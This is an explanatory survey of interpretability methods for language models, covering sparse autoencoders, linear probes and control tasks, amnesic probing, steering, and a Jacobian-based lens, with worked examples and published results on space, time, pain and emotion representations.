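Training adjusts the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to minimise

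‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, while the second penalises active features, so most of them stay at zero for any given input. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ very long. Some newer versions, called TopK autoencoders, instead keep only the k strongest features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Many features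 responded to the same concept in several languages, and some influenced the model's behaviour.

The decomposition was far from complete. Templeton and colleagues report that the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers also found features related to lying and deception, but warned that a model can have such features without lying.

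### Splitting, absorption and chance

A larger autoencoder often replaces a general feature with several specific ones, so the number of features depends partly on how many the researchers allow. The penalty can also distort features. Suppose the token "lion" activates two perpendicular features, "starts with L" and "lion", each with strength 1 and a direction of length 1. The penalty is then 2λ. If the "lion" direction absorbs the other, a single vector of length √2 gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a "starts with L" feature that stays off for "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the loss in this way when one feature occurs only with a more general one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that accurate reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together.

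The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their reading vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7 and their writing vectors did too. Autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent.

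The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many had a clear meaning, so one run can miss meaningful features that another finds. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. They concluded that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

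Separate runs agreed more for autoencoders trained with the penalty above than for TopK autoencoders. Longer training increased agreement, and adding features reduced it. Arora and colleagues, who looked for only 2,000 directions, reported that a large fraction of them recurred almost exactly in repeated runs.

### A comparison with simple probes

Autoencoder features might be useful even if they are not unique. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that use the original activations, including ordinary linear probes and classifiers based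 on principal components.

The main comparison simulated a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score. Adding autoencoder probes to the choices slightly lowered the average test score, although they were the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks. On average, they did not help when examples were few or one class was rare. Compared directly with ordinary linear probes, they did worse when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

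These results are strong evidence against using current autoencoders to detect a concept for which labelled examples exist. They are weaker evidence about whether autoencoders can find concepts that nobody has thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out other uses.

### Features that are surfaces

A more basic objection is that some features are not single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other but are both active at most points.

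Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups formed circles for the days of the week and the months, like the circle of months in word vectors. They then tested whether models use these circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the starting day's representation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the other day's vector.

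This is good evidence that the models compute with the circle as a unit. But GPT-2 has the circles and still answers almost none of these prompts correctly, so having the circles does not show that a model can do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how autoencoders represent such curved surfaces, or manifolds. An autoencoder could use the same few directions for every point on a surface, with strengths that vary smoothly. Or it could cover the surface with many local detectors, such as one for each day on a circle of weekdays.

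Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two. Rebuilding a surface took many more directions than the surface has dimensions, and the detectors overlapped. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some features that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The analysis included only autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance, so poor reconstruction does not explain these results.

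They argue that these surfaces explain several earlier criticisms. Detectors can cover a circle in many equally good ways, so runs with different starting weights could easily find different ones. Changing one detector's strength would move a vector off the surface instead of along it, which may be why controlling a model through single features is often unreliable. The explanation is plausible, but it accounts for Paulo and Belrose's result only if most of their unshared features belong to surfaces, which nobody has established.

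### Where the methods stand in 2026

Some replies to the criticisms concern what autoencoders are for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites, makes its recommendation in the title. The recommendation fits the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, whose tasks all had labels, and work by Engels and colleagues also supports it. They compared the weekday circle found through the autoencoder with one they had fitted directly, both at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. At layer 6, the autoencoder's circle still changed the model's answers strongly, while the fitted one had almost no effect.

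According to *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Jedryszek and Crook changed the training by adding penalties on the autoencoder's weights, which made different runs share more features and made controlling a model through those features more reliable. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists several alternatives to the standard design, including transcoders, which reproduce what a layer computes instead of copying its activations. But it also reports that autoencoder features still include duplicates and hidden mixtures of meanings.

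Bhalla and colleagues group features after training by how strongly one feature's activity predicts whether another is active. This recovered known surfaces for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. In their tests, grouping by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not separate the surfaces. They call grouping features after training a workaround until there are methods that look for surfaces directly. The title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) draws a similar distinction between single features that change from run to run and the spaces they span together.

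### Sparse directions and principal components

Principal components and sparse directions are different ways to define a representation's features. Unlike principal components, sparse directions can outnumber the dimensions and meet at any angle. Each vector is built from only a few sparse directions, whereas most vectors have nonzero coordinates along nearly all principal components. Sparse directions also depend on the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the random initialization, while principal components depend only on the vectors, apart from their signs and any ties in variance.

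Principal components can fail to reveal the five features in the pentagon. If the features are equally common and rarely active together, the vectors vary equally in all directions of the plane. Any two perpendicular axes then work equally well as principal components, and none of these pairs reveals that there are five features. Rare features are also hard to find with principal components. A feature that is active with strength 1 on one token in 10,000 adds only about 0.0001 to the variance, so it hardly affects the leading components, but a sparse autoencoder can give it its own direction.

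Principal components work better than an autoencoder for the days of the week, because two components can show the whole circle, which an autoencoder breaks into overlapping pieces. But Bhalla and colleagues got such clear pictures by choosing prompts that varied mainly in one concept. In ordinary text, the day of the week accounts for little of the variation between vectors, so the leading components would probably not show the circle.

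## What decoding a property from a vector shows

Researchers who find a property in a model's vectors, such as GPT-2's circle of weekdays, may be making any of four claims, and the stronger claims need more evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode the property | Predictions on new items that are clearly better than guessing |
| The vectors encode it in a form that a simple reader can use | Success with a limited probe that could not have relied on memorised items or groups |
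| The model uses it | Expected changes in behaviour when researchers change the property in the vectors and little else |
| The model has an internal model of the thing | Relations between the parts of the thing that hold in new cases and guide many kinds of answer |

Being able to decode a property from a language model's vector shows little by itself. Different prompts almost always have different vectors, so a powerful enough decoder trained on enough examples could recover anything the prompt determines, such as the latitude of a named city. The layers can, however, change how easy the latitude is to extract.

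### How to train a probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to read locations from Llama-2. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the model and recorded each layer's vector at the last token of the name. These vectors are the rows of a table A, and the places' true latitudes and longitudes are the rows of a table Y. A linear probe is a table of weights W that gives the predictions AW. Training chooses W to minimise

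‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training examples. This method is called ridge regression, and its solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose that three places have a single activation each, −1, 0 and 1, and latitudes of −20, 0 and 20 degrees. The best weight is then 40/(2 + λ), which is 20 without a penalty and 10 if λ = 2. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

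The researchers then test the probe on places that it was not trained on. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that does no better than always predicting the average value scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative score.

### Random labels

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "puppy" might always be tagged as a verb. Knowing grammar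 doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the largest could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. Limiting the hidden layer to ten units made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

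Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). It may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes the word easier to identify.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to this measure. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 94 per cent on real tags and 74 per cent on random ones, although another test had suggested that the probe learned little. Random tags still depend on the word, so a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes these tags easier to predict. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show whether the accuracy comes from the probe or the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how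 many bits it takes to describe the labels given the vectors, with the complexity of the probe counted in the total.

A control task is useful only if it tests for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The real probes' AUC was on average 0.28 higher than the controls' for one model and 0.26 higher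 for the other, so position was not the only cue.

### Place and time in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark also recorded vectors for the names of 37,539 historical figures and used them to predict each figure's year of death. For the largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion weights, linear probes reached an R² of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes less accurate.

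These results are good evidence that a simple decoder can use the information. Replacing the linear probe with one that has a hidden layer of 256 units raised R² only from 0.911 to 0.926 for places and from 0.835 to 0.839 for years of death. But even a linear probe has thousands of weights for each coordinate, and it might combine simpler features into a map that the model itself lacks.

Gurnee and Tegmark describe how this could happen. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, and a place's vector has a value of 1 along its own country's direction and 0 along the others. The probe can give France's direction a weight of 46 and Brazil's a weight of −10, roughly the latitudes of their centres. It then places Paris at 46 degrees north, less than three degrees from its true latitude. The probe learned these latitudes from its training labels, since the model represents only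 which country Paris is in.

Holding out whole groups tests whether a probe relies on a separate weight for each group, because it cannot learn a weight for a country that is missing from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark scored each prediction by the proportion of other places that the probe put closer to the target's true location than the target itself. Random predictions would score 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, the average was 0.07 for places in countries included in the training data and 0.16 for places in held-out countries. The probes tended to put held-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. For historical figures, holding out a whole century raised the score only from 0.115 to 0.119.

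They considered this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own. The model could instead have directions for larger regions, such as southern Europe, and these could place an unfamiliar country near its true location.

### The same test with static word vectors

Since nearby places tend to occur in similar contexts, word vectors also contain rough maps. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of the Llama-2 result requires a language model. He repeated the analysis with the same places, people and train-test split, but replaced the activations for each name with the average of its words' static vectors. The static vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for his own probes on Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in the family.

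Averaging words has an obvious weakness, because it cannot tell which person or place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles. Training had fitted each one to predict the words around links to that article, so it is still static, but it belongs to one particular place or person. This table compares the methods on the items that have such an entity vector:

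| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For years of death, the entity vectors match Llama-2 in R². For places, they match Pythia-2.8B in R², but their median error is twice Pythia's. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so two maps with the same R² can differ a lot in how accurately they locate a typical place.

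A predictor that is given only the country and predicts that country's average position reaches an R² of about 0.96, higher than any of the language models. A very high R² therefore doesn't require information more specific than the country. The equivalent predictor for dates, given only the century, reaches 1.00 after rounding because the dates cover nearly 2,800 years. Within countries, the correlation between true and predicted latitude was 0.36 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for the entity vectors. Within centuries, no representation put people in a meaningful order.

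Barenholtz also examined which words have vectors similar to those of places in different regions. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western places to the names of American universities, and southern places to words such as "dengue". A probe can add up many such associations to estimate a place's coordinates, even though none of these words gives a coordinate.

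In a harder test, he held out each of five continents in turn. R² was negative for every representation, including Llama-2 at −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is strong evidence that the probes had not recovered a coordinate system that works everywhere, but weaker evidence that the model has no map, because a linear probe fitted to one part of a curved surface can be badly wrong about another part. When he held out each of five periods in turn for dates, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for the static vectors.

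Another of his results shows that Llama-2 encodes some finer information about location that GloVe's vectors do not account for, at least linearly. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear model could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. On the wider set of places, the correlation for latitude within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55. The original probe had presumably used its weights mostly to separate countries, since differences between countries account for most of the variation. When he also removed what GloVe could predict beyond the country, the correlation was still 0.46.

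Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding, even on new items, does not distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. He does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. The entity vectors have an unfair advantage in his comparison, because each one already stands for a single identified item and they were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. He tested no language model larger than Llama-2-7B, and his comparison does not address experiments that change a model's activations.

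### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same comparison to claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) had reported a "pain axis" in 25 language models. They took short descriptions of painful events ending in "I feel:", such as one of a knife slicing into a finger, and subtracted the average vector of control sentences from the average vector of the painful ones. This direction separated new painful sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, and counting keywords reached 0.73.

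The pain directions separated pain from intense positive experiences in every language model, while static vectors reached an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71. Static vectors therefore captured much of the contrast between painful and other sentences, but they often failed to tell them apart when both described something intense.

The choice of control sentences also affects what a direction seems to mean. The original controls included fearful sentences, so subtracting their average removed part of what pain and fear have in common, and the cosine between the pain and fear directions was only 0.12. Subtracting the average of neutral sentences instead raised the cosine to 0.58. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static vectors.

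In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion or using direct synonyms. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral texts.

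Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same instructions. On new topics, using averaged static vectors to identify the emotion was 41 to 51 per cent accurate, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy was still 28 to 33 per cent using only the vector for each emotion's name and no training stories. A story about grief contains many words that often occur near "grief", and these still indicate the emotion when the word "grief" is banned.

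Sofroniew and colleagues ran another test, whose results are harder to explain by averaging word vectors. They gave Claude prompts such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number. The activations along the emotion vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Since the other words stayed the same, the model must be combining the number with the drug and the situation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) treats the study as evidence about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues also say their results do not imply any subjective experience.

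### Removing a property

If a model uses a property, removing the property from the vectors should make the model worse at tasks that depend on it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always choosing the most common label.

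They then measured how well BERT could still identify the words of a sentence. In the main experiment BERT could see these words, so it started at about 94 per cent. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
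| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing information about part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which suggests that BERT uses part of speech. Removing information about where phrases start did no damage, although a probe could decode it well above chance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in layers before the point where they intervened.

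The result also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where a phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, slightly more than removing random directions did. Anyone claiming that a model does not use a property should therefore specify the task and the part of the network.

The last row of the table shows that removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors destroys almost everything, whichever directions are removed. To check whether they had removed too much, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech, but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two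 methods that should remove the property more precisely.

Removing too little can also mislead. If a model encodes a property along several directions, it may perform just as well after one of them is removed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe after the removal and states that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". If the new probe can still decode the property, unchanged behaviour is not evidence that the model doesn't need it.

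### Adding a direction

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether their emotion vectors affect Claude's preferences. They asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their results against each other. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

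They then added an emotion vector at the words for half of the activities, leaving the rest unsteered. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model chose half the time would be chosen 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering was closely related to the correlation without steering (r = 0.85). This agreement matters because steering alone shows only that later layers respond to a direction, which may have no role in the model's ordinary behaviour.

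Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar test for time. They found a single unit in Llama-2-7B whose weights resembled the probe's direction for dates. When they fixed its activation at different values, the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book changed. They compared this unit with nine randomly chosen units in the same layer. This is evidence, from only three examples, that the model uses the unit to date works of art.

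A strong intervention can push activations into a region they never reach in normal use, where the output may change for reasons unrelated to the property. A direction can also carry other properties that appeared with the intended one in the training examples. Rizwan and colleagues found a related problem with editing facts in a model's weights, where an edit also changed the model's answers to prompts that shared words with the edited one.

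### Describing activations in words

A probe looks only for properties that researchers have thought of in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a method that instead produces a list of words for any activation. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in a token's vector h would change the final-layer vectors at that token and later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get one table for the layer:

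J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies the activation h by the Jacobian J, normalises the result and applies the model's unembedding table to give every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The logit lens skips the multiplication by J, which makes it less reliable in early layers.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check this, the researchers replaced the vector's component along the "spider" direction with one along the "ant" direction, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time.

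The "spider" direction might have worked only because it partly encoded the answer, 8. The researchers therefore also swapped the directions for the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept, the animal, took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then finds the number of legs.

In a further test on 90 prompts, the researchers built an ordinary probe for the intermediate concept by averaging activations, then split its direction into a sum of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also prevented the swap from changing the J-lens part. Most of a probe's direction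 may therefore contribute little to how the model reaches this kind of answer.

The J-lens can also list a word that plays no part in the task. The researchers gave the model four tasks on eight passages and found the name of the passage's language in the list at similar rates for all four. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author in that language. The swap did not affect how well the model continued the passage in Spanish or detected a switch into another language. The model must have used some other representation of Spanish for these two tasks.

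The J-lens list can leave out information that the model uses. When Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no character counts appeared in the J-lens. Counts appeared only when a question required them. The method also covers only single-token concepts, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Showing that the model uses a listed word requires a swap test. Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's models, although *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, aims to reproduce a small example on an open model.

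### What an internal model would require

A network can use a property of something without having an internal model of that thing. In another J-lens experiment, researchers replaced the network's representation of "France" with that of "China" on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The network then gave the answers for China. Across 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the swap was twice as strong. The network can therefore use one representation to answer several questions. But it could have memorised each fact about China separately, so this does not show that it has an internal model of the country.

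To test whether a model has a map, researchers could change a city's represented position without changing its country, then ask the model about distances, directions and neighbouring towns. If the model has a map, all its answers should change to fit the new position, including those about pairs of cities that texts rarely mention together.

Board games make such tests easier because the rules determine which moves are legal in each position. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on sequences of Othello moves and found that its activations represented the board. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board. This is stronger evidence of an internal model than the probes for place and time provide, although the network was small and trained only on Othello.

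### A probe for "the user is a doctor"

Suppose a probe on a chatbot's activations detects with 90 per cent accuracy whether the user is a doctor. If only one user in ten is a doctor, always answering "not a doctor" would be just as accurate. The test set should therefore contain equal numbers of doctors and non-doctors, so that guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

Even then, 90 per cent can mean very different things. These are invented results for two chatbots:

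| Test | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on new conversations | 90% | 90% |
| Averaged static word vectors on the same conversations | 88% | 70% |
| Probe trained on a random label for each topic | 87% | 56% |
| Probe on topics absent from its training | 63% | 87% |
| Doctors against nurses and patients with similar questions | 57% | 85% |

The probe on chatbot A probably detects medical topics. A probe on static vectors is almost as accurate, and the probe on chatbot A can memorise an arbitrary label for each topic. Its accuracy falls close to chance when the topic is new or no longer separates doctors from other people. It would often classify a patient who writes "my doctor told me to ask about this" as a doctor.

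Chatbot B's activations seem to encode the user's profession in a form that a simple probe can read. The probe still works when a doctor asks about cooking, and it can distinguish a doctor from a nurse. Word order may help with that distinction, but averaging static word vectors discards it. For example, "I'm a doctor, not a nurse" and "I'm a nurse, not a doctor" have identical averages because they contain the same words.

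These tests do not show whether chatbot B uses the profession when it replies. To find out, researchers could add the probe's direction in conversations that do not mention a job and check whether the replies become more technical. They should compare the effect with those of random directions of the same length and a direction for medical topics, which might also make replies more technical. They could also remove the probe's direction from doctors' conversations, train a new probe to confirm that the profession is no longer readable, and check whether the chatbot starts explaining basic terms.

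To have an internal model of the user, a chatbot would need to do more than change its vocabulary. It should infer several things from the user's profession, such as that the user can examine a patient or order a blood test. It should also revise these inferences when the user adds, "Sorry, I should have said that I'm writing a novel about a doctor." The medical words are still in the conversation, so a chatbot that only associates them with doctors would continue to treat the user as one.
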